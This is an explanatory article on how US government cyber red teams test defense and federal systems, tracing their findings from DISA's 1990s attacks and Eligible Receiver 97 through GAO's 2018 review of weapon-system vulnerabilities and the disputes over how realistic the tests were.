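# What Government Cyber Red Teams Found in US Defense and Federal Systems

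## How government cyber red teams test a system

A cyber red team is a group that an organization authorizes to attack its own systems as a chosen adversary would, to see what the attack can achieve and whether the defenders notice. The US government has used such teams since the 1990s against its weapons, military networks and civilian agencies, and has published some of their findings. The largest user is the Department of Defense (DoD), which has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, DoD formally defines a red team as a multidisciplinary group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities.

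*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a simple model of the attacks a red team imitates. An attacker studies a system for weaknesses, uses one to get in, and then expands that access enough to reach the real goal, sometimes waiting for a good moment to act. The defender has to keep the attacker out, detect any break-in, stop the attack and restore whatever it damaged. Security tests differ mainly in how much of this sequence they cover.

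### Red teams and other kinds of security test

A vulnerability scan is the narrowest test. Software checks each machine for known flaws and missing updates. This is well suited to finding flaws like the one attackers used to breach the credit bureau Equifax in mid-May 2017, when a fix had been available since March. But a scan finds only flaws that have already been catalogued, and it does not show whether an intruder could combine several minor ones.

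In a penetration test, testers try to exploit a system's flaws, normally within limits agreed with its owner. A successful attempt proves that a flaw is usable and shows where it leads. In the 2013 theft from the retailer Target, which GAO also recounts, the attackers got in through a refrigeration and air-conditioning subcontractor. They reached the payment system because it shared a network with a system unrelated to payments. Testers told to examine only the payment system would probably not have started at the subcontractor. If defenders know about a test, it also cannot show how they would respond without warning.

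A compliance audit compares a system with a list of required safeguards, or controls. Much of the evidence for federal agencies' yearly ratings under FISMA, the law on their security programs, comes from this kind of comparison. The Pentagon's version is the Risk Management Framework, the procedure for authorizing a system to operate. According to SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022), a set of slides that the Pentagon cleared for release, weapons programs had historically attended only to this framework, and usually no one had to test its controls against a representative threat. Sarah Standard (2021), a Pentagon testing official, had similarly criticized a checklist mindset and listed excuses that test agencies had heard from programs, including that a program had "inherited" its cybersecurity. An audit can show that a control is missing, but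 not whether an existing control would stop an attacker.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they find, as the Pentagon has done since 2016. It can get many people to test a public website, but it is less useful for a closed weapon system that outsiders cannot reach. Because the payment is for the flaw itself, participants also have little reason to find out what an intruder could do after exploiting it.

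A red team starts with a goal, such as copying a set of plans or halting a fuel delivery, and tries to reach it by any permitted route while the ordinary defenders go about their work. It is the only one of these methods that tests the whole sequence, including the people, but it can miss weaknesses. A team that gets in with a weak password may never look for other ways in, and running out of time doesn't prove that there was no way in. GAO judged that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses in its weapons, in part because of limits like these.

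### Who does the testing

Each military service has its own operational test agency. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), and the Marine Corps has the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Pentagon's test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees their work. Congress created it in 1983 to assess weapons before mass production. The office approves the test plans of every program on its oversight list and reports to Congress each year. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the office cut that list from 251 programs to 152 in 2025, after losing more than half its staff. Being off the list has mattered in practice, since another excuse Standard collected was that the test office's rules were only a recommendation for programs it did not oversee.

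Under Instruction 8585.01, issued in January 2024 (DoD, 2024), the department's red teams need certification from the National Security Agency (NSA) and accreditation from US Cyber Command. An official responsible for the network must also authorize access for each event. The teams test systems that the department is buying, look for weaknesses in networks already in use, and play the enemy in exercises. The combatant commands are joint headquarters, each responsible for a region or function. The test office arranges red teams for their exercises through its Cyber Assessment Program, which began in fiscal 2003. Some test agencies have their own red teams. OPTEVFOR's commander ordered the agency to create one in March 2019, according to its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025).

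On the civilian side, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends red teams into federal agencies and, on request, into companies that run critical infrastructure. Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal departments, can also attack their own department's systems during an audit and publish the results.

### The cooperative assessment

The Pentagon's two-part method dates from August 2014, when Michael Gilmore, then head of the test office, signed DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014). The memorandum replaced an earlier six-step process and required weapons to be tested against cyberattack as rigorously as against missiles, artillery and electronic warfare. It covered any system on the oversight list that could send or receive digital data, even by USB stick. A system with a two-way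 link to an outside network had to go through both parts, even if it had a security accreditation.

Testers begin with a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, which they conduct openly. The team reads design documents, inspects the equipment, interviews staff, runs scanners, tries passwords and uses attack tools on the weaknesses it finds. It tests the system in its intended environment, with typical operators and administrators present. The aim is to list every significant weakness and the risk that someone will exploit it.

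The memorandum sets the minimum that the team must record. The team checks sixteen basic safeguards, including whether administrators have changed the default passwords and whether anyone promptly reviews the audit logs. It describes each weakness and assigns it a severity code. For each break-in technique, the team records where it started from, how long it took, whether it worked and how difficult it was. "Low" difficulty means that a person without training or material support could do it, "medium" requires some of both, and "high" requires state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state would have. The team also records how many passwords it tried to crack, how many it cracked, and the reason for each failure.

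These results go to the program office so that it can make repairs. They can also stand in for the reconnaissance that a real attacker would do.

### The adversarial assessment

The adversarial assessment tests whether a unit can still do its job with the system while someone attacks it. An NSA-certified team plays an attacker whose skill and methods the intelligence community has validated, and tries several ways in. Meanwhile, the unit carries out a representative mission over a network with the expected traffic. The unit's own administrators and defenders take part, as do more distant specialists who defend many networks at once. The attacking team tries to exploit each weakness far enough to harm the mission.

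Red teams vary in how much they know about a system before they attack it. Under the 2014 procedures, a team may use as much information from the cooperative assessment as it needs if it has too little opportunity to do its own reconnaissance, or if the planners want to be sure that it attacks every critical weakness. A quick success therefore does not show how fast an outsider with no prior knowledge would break in. However, a foreign intelligence service can study a target for as long as it likes, and information from the assessment is a fair substitute for that study.

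A few people on the defending side have to know about the test. DoD provides for trusted agents, who sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive any information about the red team. DoD components must also report red-team activity so that commanders can distinguish it from a real intrusion. If the other defenders knew about the test, the time they took to notice the red team would be a poor measure of how quickly they would detect a real intruder.

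Observers then time how long the defenders take to detect each intrusion and contain it, and how long the unit takes to recover its capabilities. They also note what revealed the intrusion. They measure the loss in mission performance, preferably with the same measures they use for the rest of the weapon's testing. Where direct measurement would be unsafe or impractical, experts grade the effect as minor, major or severe. For financial systems, testers must also consider fraud.

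Planners may replace part of an attack with a white card, a simulated event that participants respond to as if it had happened. They may do this because the system is too fragile, or too important to current operations, for a live attack. They may also do it because the red team could not get in and they still want to see how the unit reacts. A failed break-in is evidence that the system can resist attack, but if the live attack was never tried, the system's resistance is unknown. A summary that reports only the unit's reaction therefore leaves out important information about the system's security.

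Neither assessment can replace the other. The cooperative assessment examines the machine thoroughly but provides little evidence about the defenders, because nothing unexpected happens for them to notice. The adversarial assessment tests the defenders too, but it follows only a few attack paths to their end. The test office wants the cooperative assessment done first, and its planning checklist includes a separate report before the adversarial one begins. This gives the program a chance to fix the faults already found. If it doesn't, the red team will use its scarce time on faults that a scanner could have found.

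### One vehicle, two assessments

The ACV-30 is a recent case. It is a variant of the Marine Corps' Amphibious Combat Vehicle, which carries infantry from ships to inland objectives, with a 30mm cannon in a remotely operated turret. According to DOT&E's *Amphibious Combat Vehicle (ACV) Family of Vehicles (FoV)*, the Marine Corps test agency did the cooperative assessment in June 2024. The main operational test ran from February to April 2025 in Maryland and California, and the adversarial assessment followed in May 2025 at Camp Pendleton, California.

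The test office approved the plans, observed the tests and found them adequate. It planned to publish its findings in a classified report in the last quarter of 2025. The public account gives the dates and places of the tests, but not whether the red team got into the vehicle, what it did there or whether the crew noticed.

The adversarial assessment came too late to inform the decision to start buying the vehicle, though it could still shape repairs and tactics. The Marine Corps awarded the production contract for the base vehicle in March 2025, two months before the assessment, and the contract for the turret in August. The Navy had already authorized production of future variants after an earlier decision on the troop carrier.

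### How the rules changed after 2014

In April 2018 the test office replaced the 2014 procedures with a memorandum of the same title. The new memorandum described the purpose of testing as finding out whether a system enables its operators to carry out critical missions. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E Guidance* (2018), issued the following month, listed what a realistic test may have to include besides users and defenders: embedded software, maintainers, the help desk, training and support documents.

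DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) cancelled the 2018 memorandum in December 2024 and combined cyberattack in one manual with physical weapons, electronic attack, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The manual keeps both cooperative and adversarial testing. Programs must repeat cooperative tests for successive acquisition decisions, but whether they must repeat adversarial tests depends on which acquisition route the department is using. A red team must be certified by NSA if the test runs on the department's own networks. Planners begin with a mission-based risk assessment, which identifies the functions essential to the mission and how an attacker might reach them.

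Test agencies have considerable discretion. OPTEVFOR tells its staff that they may not need to retest a system if the program has corrected nothing, no change has opened a new attack path and no new threat has appeared. An earlier verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" then carries forward. The agency also suggests a reduced evaluation for an application that runs inside an environment testers have already examined, provided the application opens no new way in.

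More of the work now happens in developmental testing, while engineers are still building the system. The guidebook presented in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) replaces an older sequence of six phases with repeated rounds of testing and fixing. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, requires such testing even for prototypes, and for systems already in service when their software, hardware or mission changes in specified ways. ExecutiveGov reported that a new manual ties the test results to decisions on whether a system may operate.

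DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) commits the office to overhauling test policy and manuals and to using data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and the Risk Management Framework. More data should help with coverage, and flaws are cheaper to fix early. However, the framework's records are the compliance evidence that the 2022 slides criticized for lacking a realistic attacker. They might help testers decide where to look, but they would be a poor replacement for an adversarial assessment.

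### Which attacker the team plays

A test result is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. The Pentagon sorts attackers by skill into four threat tiers, which GAO defines as follows.

| Threat tier | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organized cyber capability and knows only what is public about the target |
| Limited | Uses publicly available tools to spy on or attack unencrypted networks that are easy to reach; does some limited planning |
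| Moderate | Uses customized malware to gather intelligence widely, gets into more isolated networks and sometimes causes limited effects on critical defense networks |
| Advanced | May run long and complex operations, combine several intelligence sources to reach high-value networks and learn the target in technical detail |

The attacker's starting position also matters. An insider has legitimate access, such as an employee's account, which a red team can borrow to simulate this position. A near-sider has no account but can get close enough to plug something into the system. A remote attacker starts with neither an account nor physical proximity. Near-siders are particularly relevant to weapons because many weapons have no direct internet connection, but an attacker might still reach them through a USB device or a compact disc.

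An attacker's skill and starting access can offset each other. A nascent attacker with an administrator's password may do more damage than a moderate one who has to start from outside an isolated vehicle. Under the 2014 procedures, testers should therefore describe how a system's vulnerability depends on both the attacker's experience and the ways into it.

The tier in a test plan describes the adversary that the team is allowed to imitate. Even an advanced adversary will use a default password if one works, so the difficulty grade of the technique that succeeded is a better guide to who else could have carried out the attack. In the tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, testers often succeeded with relatively simple tools.

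### What counts as success

Suppose a red team attacks the system that schedules fuel deliveries for an air base. It gains access when it takes over a clerk's account. If its goal was to be able to alter the schedule, it reaches its objective when it finds a way to do so. The mission suffers only if aircraft then stay on the ground for lack of fuel, which may not happen if the base keeps a paper copy of the schedule and checks it. Writers often describe all three results as the team having "got in" or "taken control", though each is harder to achieve than the one before and needs its own evidence.

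The rules of a test can limit how far a red team may go. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2014 reports that red teams in that year's exercises could act more realistically on live networks than before. But the rules still tended to restrict them to gaining access and copying information, and to exclude disruptive acts such as denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops serving its users. The exercises are therefore good evidence about access and theft, but much weaker evidence about whether an enemy could have stopped an operation, because the teams were mostly not allowed to try.

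Detection and response also need careful assessment. A sensor may raise an alert that no one reads or that an analyst mistakes for a fault. Defenders may recognize the intruder and close one compromised account, such as a clerk's, while the red team keeps two others they have not found. A response is effective only if it ends the attacker's access or at least repairs the damage before it affects operations, for example by restoring a fuel schedule before the aircraft need it. The 2014 procedures usefully separate the time to detect an intrusion from the time to contain it, but they ask for a containment time only for intrusions that defenders detected. The average containment time can therefore look excellent even when defenders missed most of the attack.

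## The first measured attacks on Pentagon networks, 1992 to 2011

In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supports the military's shared networks, began attacking Pentagon computers over the internet to test their defenses. By the spring of 1996 it had made 38,000 attacks on sites across the military services and defense agencies, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1996). GAO published figures for every stage, from DISA's attempts to the defenders' reports of the attacks, which is rare for tests of Pentagon networks.

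| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by DISA | 38,000 | |
| Attacks that gained access | about 24,700 | 65% |
| Successful attacks that the target detected | 988 | 4% |
| Detected attacks that the target reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The defenders missed about 23,700 successful break-ins. GAO found that most administrators had too little security training and too little time for security work, and that many of the department's policies set no standards for reporting an attack. The Air Force ran similar tests and had a better record of detecting and reacting to the attacks. Defense officials credited its larger and more experienced emergency response team.

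Real intruders also went unnoticed. In March and April 1994, two hackers made more than 150 intrusions into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research center in New York. The Air Force did not know about them for at least three days.

GAO wrote that only about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active defensive response, but 267 reports out of 24,700 successful attacks is 1 in 93. GAO probably used the wrong total, since 267 out of all 38,000 attacks is 1 in 142. DISA estimated that the department might have suffered 250,000 real attacks in 1995, when installations officially reported 559. Multiplying 559 by 150 gives only about 84,000, so the estimate needs some further assumption.

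GAO also misstated the success rate in a summary of testimony from the same day, also titled *Information Security* (1996). It stated that hackers got into the department's systems 65% of the time, but that was the rate for DISA's own testers, and nobody had measured the rate for hackers. In the same summary, GAO misreported 250,000 attacks as 250,000 computer systems attacked.

DISA could report successes as a share of attempts because it made thousands of separate attacks and could record each result. But it counted attacks, not machines, so one weak server could appear in the count many times. Attempts are harder to count in a military exercise. A red team may fail with one technique, spend a week on another and then get in, which could count as one success in one campaign or one in two attempts. The team also attacks only a few units a year, and a published count might reveal which of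 them had failed. In its later reports on exercises, the Pentagon's test office mostly described success with words such as "high" and "typically".

### Eligible Receiver 97

DISA's attacks tested computers, but not whether commanders could keep operating during a coordinated campaign. The Joint Staff tested that from June 9 to 13, 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The best-known account is Kaplan's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), an excerpt from his history of cyber war. Readers can now check parts of it against declassified documents.

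According to Kaplan, the exercise was the idea of NSA's director, Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, who spent a year getting permission for it. NSA's lawyers relied on a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests if the defense secretary consented in writing. Their one restriction was that the red team could use only commercially available equipment and software. The team of 25 prepared for about three and a half months, studying the military's networks and choosing which computers to attack. Only the people running or monitoring the exercise were supposed to know about it, and an NSA lawyer had to approve every step.

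The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a declassified briefing from 1998 or later, supports the account of the limit on tools. It describes all the attacks as using commonly available hacker tools. The size of the team is less certain, but Sobczak's *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (2015) put it at a few dozen. The sources also disagree on when the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued the governing instruction. Kaplan gives February 1997, but the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides from the summer of 1997, gives April 1994. Kaplan may be describing a revision.

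The attack had two phases, and only the second was real. In the first, hackers supposedly attacked power systems and overloaded 911 lines in eight mainland cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The Joint Chiefs of Staff labeled this phase simulated, though planners based it on an assessment of actual weaknesses. In the second phase, NSA broke into military computers. Its priority targets were the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in wartime, the Defense Logistics Agency, and four combatant commands (Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations). The team changed and removed data, and disrupted email and telephone service.

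People who retold the story often missed this distinction. Sobczak wrote that the attackers had "cracked critical infrastructure systems". He also quoted a Pentagon spokesman who said the department had learned that hackers could have a dramatic impact on the power grid. The grid attack was simulated, so the evidence for that lesson was the planners' assessment, not a successful break-in.

Kaplan says the first phase was a tabletop game, but he claims more about the military side than the documents do. He writes that the red team penetrated the entire defense establishment's network in four days, whereas the Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed intrusions into "many computer systems". GAO had counted more than 2.1 million computers and 10,000 local networks in the department a year earlier. Better evidence supports the claim that the team reached a wide range of important targets. The 1997 slides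 list briefings and assistance visits to all six priority targets between June 23 and July 3, which would make sense if the red team had got into each of them.

Kaplan is the main source for the team's methods. Many computers had no password, or one like "12345", and NSA staff found other passwords by searching the trash. The team had the most trouble with the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, until a team member telephoned, posed as a Pentagon technician and asked for the password. In most systems the team only left a marker, but in some it altered messages, deleted files and reformatted hard drives.

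The evidence on detection is weaker than DISA's because it includes no counts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the department had little ability to detect or assess cyberattacks. Kaplan reports that only one person responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit in the Pacific who took a server offline on his own initiative. Staff did see some signs of attack, however. *National Pride*, a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff slides prepared for use during the exercise, lists 25 of 150 warning signs of information warfare as active, including denial-of-service attacks and possession of passwords to US networks. Some of those signs may have come from the exercise script rather than from anything defenders noticed.

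The exercise also had a physical side, which Martelle (2018) pieced together from newly released documents in *Eligible Receiver 97*. The scenario included the hijacking of a ship and attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. It is unclear how much of this anyone acted out, since Martelle calls the hijacking "real-world" in one place and the events in the same slides entirely fictional in another. He also quotes Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, as saying that the team did only about 30% of what it could have done. This is a participant's estimate, and it can't be checked against the public evidence.

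The Joint Chiefs of Staff found that national decision-making was too slow for the speed of the attacks. This conclusion needs particular caution because some of the slowness may have come from the exercise's design. Byron, a Marine major general in the directorate of the Joint Staff's policy planners, complained in *Observation Report* that the exercise gave the planners no explicit role. Only four of the directorate's officers were extensively involved, and other participants dismissed an attempt to explain the policy implications as irrelevant.

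### What officials changed

After a briefing on the results, Kaplan writes, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and no one knew. The question soon came up again, in February 1998, when real attackers used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system to enter military computers. Officials worried about a link to planned operations in the Gulf. The trail ran through the United Arab Emirates and Harvard, among other places, but the attackers turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, possibly with a foreign mentor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the incident, code-named Solar Sunrise, as confirmation of what the exercise had found. Kaplan also reports that the Eligible Receiver red team came across real intruders with French internet addresses, and he concludes that they were foreign spies. Solar Sunrise is a reason to doubt that conclusion,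 because it showed that an address is poor evidence of who is behind an intrusion.

In December 1998 the department created its first joint cyber command, the Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense. Martelle credits Eligible Receiver with this and traces US Cyber Command back to it through several reorganizations. The exercise clearly helped, but Solar Sunrise happened between it and the task force's creation, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. GAO's *Information Security*, a later report on incident response, still listed six areas that needed work, including a department-wide process for regularly checking networks for weaknesses.

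Repairs began quickly. By the time of the 1997 slides, NSA had given DISA a list of 80% of the vulnerabilities and expected to finish compiling the rest by August 1. Restoration was still continuing. The slides don't confirm Sobczak's claims that the vulnerabilities were in DISA's own computers and that DISA took months to restore its systems. It is harder to establish whether the repairs lasted. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) reports that the department's technical staff was shrinking while the territory they had to defend was growing.

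### Red teams in regular exercises

The 1997 slides also proposed using red teams in later exercises to check that the fixes worked. Congress eventually required something similar in the fiscal 2003 appropriations bill, which directed the combatant commands and military services to hold realistic evaluations during major exercises. The evaluations had to cover "information assurance", the usual term at the time for protecting information and networks, and interoperability, meaning whether different systems could exchange information. The test office, DOT&E, would report on progress each year. According to DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, the office received $7.6 million to start, and DoD planned to spend $156 million through fiscal 2009. By fiscal 2014 DOT&E was calling the work the Cybersecurity Assessment Program.

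Planning took up most of the first year. The first scheduled exercise was Pacific Command's Terminal Fury in December 2003. In a full assessment, a "blue team" openly scanned the network about six months before the exercise, a "green team" helped the unit fix the problems the scan had found, and a red team attacked during the exercise.

DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises* records six full assessments in fiscal 2004. Every blue and red team found vulnerabilities. Most were basic, such as unprotected servers, and a trained administrator could easily have fixed them. A DOT&E chart also suggested that units that accepted a full assessment could withstand more skilled attackers than units that accepted less than a full one. This is weak evidence that the assessments improved security, because commanders who volunteered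 for a red team may already have been better prepared, and because DOT&E extrapolated the result for units that didn't take part.

DOT&E's *Information Assurance* chapter for fiscal 2005, a year with 15 full assessments, provides more direct evidence. Assessors saw the same units improve significantly between the blue team's visit and the red team's attack. The gains did not always last, because some units left known problems unfixed and others brought old ones back by loading outdated backup disks. Opposing forces also routinely got past badge checks and doors, and sensitive information still turned up in unguarded trash eight years after Eligible Receiver.

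Red teams faced limits on disruptive attacks in fiscal 2006, as they did in fiscal 2014. In its *Information Assurance* chapter for fiscal 2006, the test office complained that these limits gave defenders little practice in restoring a damaged network and didn't force them to look for an intruder, and it asked for more aggressive attacks. Commanders had a reasonable objection, because a red team that shut down the network on the first day could have ruined an exercise meant to train thousands of people in other things.

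By fiscal 2009 the program covered 25 exercises. DOT&E's *Information Assurance* chapter for that year describes overall intrusion success as high, without giving a rate. Defenders had become better at resisting and detecting short attacks, but long, stealthy attacks succeeded more often, and defenders detected few of them. Most exercises allowed only short attempts, and the simulated attackers were generally well below the level of a leading nation state. The office warned that its results might be too optimistic. Of six specific problems that assessors had reported to senior leaders, the responsible organizations had fully fixed two and partly fixed four.

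In fiscal 2010, all the red teams reported that getting in was becoming harder, according to DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*. Defenders blocked particular attacks in several cases but rarely kept a team out completely, and the teams typically succeeded given enough time. Detection and reaction remained poor, with some early signs of improvement where the department had installed new monitoring software on individual computers. Protection had improved more than detection, which had also been the weakest stage in DISA's tests. The report gives no counts, so the change in detection from DISA's 4% can't be calculated.

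In September 2010 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed a memorandum calling for more realistic attacks. In February 2011 he ordered that every major exercise include a realistic cyber adversary, according to C4I Technology News (2012), which cited the test office's annual report. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* describes 23 assessments in fiscal 2011, in which some areas of network defense improved modestly and others lost earlier gains. The office again judged that the defenses it observed would not stop an advanced adversary from harming the missions. Exercises were supposed to be getting harder by then, so some of the decline may reflect tougher tests rather than weaker defenses.

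## Weapon systems and military commands under test, 2012 to 2018

The early red-team tests concentrated on networks and office computers. Test officials told GAO that until about 2014 many Pentagon officials did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Program offices tried to avoid assessments by arguing that their systems had no cybersecurity requirements. Testing of weapons then grew quickly, and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the results. GAO's report, published in October 2018, describes attacks on weapons in much more detail than the test office's annual reports from the same years. The annual reports are more useful for the number of tests and for the results in military commands.

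GAO read reports on selected weapons that the Defense Department had tested between 2012 and 2017. They covered several kinds of weapon and at least one program from each military service. GAO also interviewed officials from nine major programs, chosen to represent every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems, so the officials' views may not be typical. GAO did not name the weapons or say how many test reports it had read, and readers cannot calculate a success rate from its findings.

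GAO's main finding was that testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could stop a system from doing its job, in nearly all weapons under development. GAO also stated the finding more narrowly, as covering only major programs that had gone through operational testing. The evidence supports only the narrower version, since some weapons had never had a cyber test.

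GAO based even that version of the finding partly on other people's summaries. One was the fiscal 2017 report from the test office, DOT&E, which wrote that operational tests "consistently discovered" such vulnerabilities. The other, from the Defense Science Board in 2013, was about IT systems and networks. For fiscal 2014, DOT&E reported significant vulnerabilities in nearly every program that had a cyber test, but critical ones only in most, so "nearly all" may be slightly too strong for critical vulnerabilities.

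### Getting in and taking control

GAO's examples come from different weapons and don't describe the faults of any single one. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. In another, a team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One test official told GAO that timings like these were a poor measure of security. The official argued that a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system, so it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to break. GAO still included the nine-second example, but only to show how easy the attack had been.

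Passwords were a common problem. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software whose default password nobody had changed, and testers looked the password up on the internet. Several teams also got past security controls with free information or software found online. One weapon limited each user to the functions their job required, a standard safeguard for which a compliance audit might well have given it credit. But its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

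Once inside, teams could often move through the system and gain more privileges until they controlled some or all of it. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and disrupted the system to see how the operators would respond. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. The terminal takeover is the strongest result because the team interfered with the operators' work. The download proves that a spy could have stolen the data, but it is not evidence that the weapon would have failed in combat.

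In some tests an ordinary scan shut down parts of the weapon system, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. Scanning takes little skill and most attackers would do it, so an enemy might disable such a weapon by accident.

At least one weapon did better, satisfactorily keeping out remote users but not insiders or people who could get near the equipment, such as a visitor on a tour of a Navy ship. This protection is valuable because a foreign attacker would first have to recruit someone or get a person close to the equipment. GAO did not report how many of the other takeovers began with inside access. If many did, they are good evidence of weak internal defenses but do little to show that an attacker on another continent could have reached the weapon.

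### What operators noticed

Operators missed some attacks completely. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Operators also failed to discover a team that was deliberately "noisy" and made no effort to hide.

In several tests, the equipment recorded the attack but nobody acted on the record. Intrusion detection software correctly flagged some teams' activity, but the users didn't know about the warnings. In one test, the software's indicator was always red, and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several teams left traces in system logs that nobody reviewed, and one weapon had no written procedure for reviewing them. One team rebooted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack. The system's operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. More sensors would not have helped in these cases. The system that kept crashing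 probably needed more reliable software before anyone could expect its operators to recognize an attack.

*Information Assurance and Interoperability*, DOT&E's chapter for fiscal 2012, describes a similar problem at military headquarters, where exercise participants mistook attacks for maintenance problems, poor system performance or quirks of the exercise. They ignored or failed to report some of these events, so network defenders and commanders did not know the true state of their own networks. Participants could ask whether the red team had caused a problem, but they found the procedure slow and in several cases skipped it.

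When a weapon's operators missed an attack, the test team told them about it to see how they would respond. Some of GAO's evidence on response therefore comes from operators who had a warning that a real attacker would not give, and some of them still could not respond effectively. In one test, the operators noticed the intrusion attempts themselves and tried to block them, but the team easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the weapon after the attack.

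### Known flaws that stayed open

One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities an earlier assessment had found, and the next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials told GAO that they had found a solution but that no one had put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. GAO gave no figure for how often programs fixed their vulnerabilities.

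Security flaws are harder to fix in weapons than in office computers, partly because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Officials from one program said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, although fully testing an update could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places. These constraints are good reasons for delaying updates, but much weaker reasons for leaving a default password unchanged.

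DOT&E's reports suggest that many programs made repairs. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E reported that program managers had worked to resolve the vulnerabilities from earlier years, and that testers then found new ones. Some repairs required changes to hardware, system architecture or training. Other programs planned badly and left too little time for cooperative testing and repairs before the adversarial assessment.

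Programs also found many flaws later than they should have. Congress raised this concern about acquisition programs in general in 2010, and DOT&E responded by adding a section on late discoveries to its annual report. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reports about 400 vulnerabilities across 33 systems in fiscal 2013, or roughly 12 per system. Developmental testing could have revealed about 90% of them. The same year's DOT&E chapter on cybersecurity, which covers tests of 21 systems, similarly concludes that developmental testing could have revealed most problems. The total of 400 is a poor measure of danger, because a single critical flaw can matter more than a dozen minor ones.

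In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E proposed requiring programs to demonstrate that they had no critical vulnerabilities before they could move to the next stage of acquisition, and again before the military put the system into service. Testers had found critical vulnerabilities in most of the programs they examined the year before, so the rule could have delayed a large share of the Pentagon's purchases.

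DOT&E reported in fiscal 2016 that the department had no established way to check the security of weapons already in service. The command exercises included systems in service, but most of these were command-and-control systems at headquarters. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, Congress ordered the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. When GAO reported in 2018, the evaluations were under way, but the department still had no permanent process for repeating them.

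### The dispute over realism

Many of the program officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure because of the security controls they had applied. Some of these systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one defense agency could list their controls but could not point to any test results.

Other officials had seen test results but disputed them because they considered the tests unrealistic. Officials from one program complained that testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Those from another objected that testers had asked for details of the system's design.

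Test organizations and NSA officials rejected this. They answered that real adversaries do not face a test team's limits on time and money. The extra information and access compensated for those limits and let testers simulate moderate to advanced attackers more closely.

The tests were severely limited. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system because outside factors cut its test short. Testers could not attack one contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. In another test, security concerns kept the team from attacking through classified networks. Several teams had to simulate a weapon's connections to other systems or work with only some of them. The teams generally did not look for counterfeit parts or attack specialized components such as industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery like a ship's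 engines. They also tended to imitate attackers with low to moderate capabilities.

The program officials were right that a team with a head start will gain control sooner, but that doesn't explain why so many simple attacks worked. An attacker can look up a default password without a design document, for example. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E judged that testers could have found nearly all the vulnerabilities with novice or intermediate techniques, and the teams didn't need advanced ones.

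Program officials' assumption that adversaries lack design information was also doubtful, since some real attackers had at least some of that information. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E cited numerous reports that unclassified data had been stolen from defense contractors. It set up a team of engineers, red-team members and intelligence experts to work out what an attacker could do with the stolen data. By the next year, according to DOT&E, such teams had examined how an adversary could combine stolen documents to improve an attack on particular systems.

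The testers justified the help as a way to simulate moderate to advanced attackers, but most of the tests that GAO read about used nascent to moderate techniques. The teams often had a strong attacker's knowledge, a weaker attacker's tools and much less time than a determined attacker would have, so it is hard to assign their tests to a single threat tier. The restrictions probably hid more flaws than the help revealed, because the help mostly saved time while the restrictions put whole networks and components out of reach.

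The tests in GAO's report covered systems in the later stages of development, not weapons in service in 2018, and programs had a chance to repair the flaws before the systems entered service. Most of the designs predated the stricter policies the department had introduced since 2014. Many older weapons, however, had entered service without any such test, and nobody knew whether their security was better or worse.

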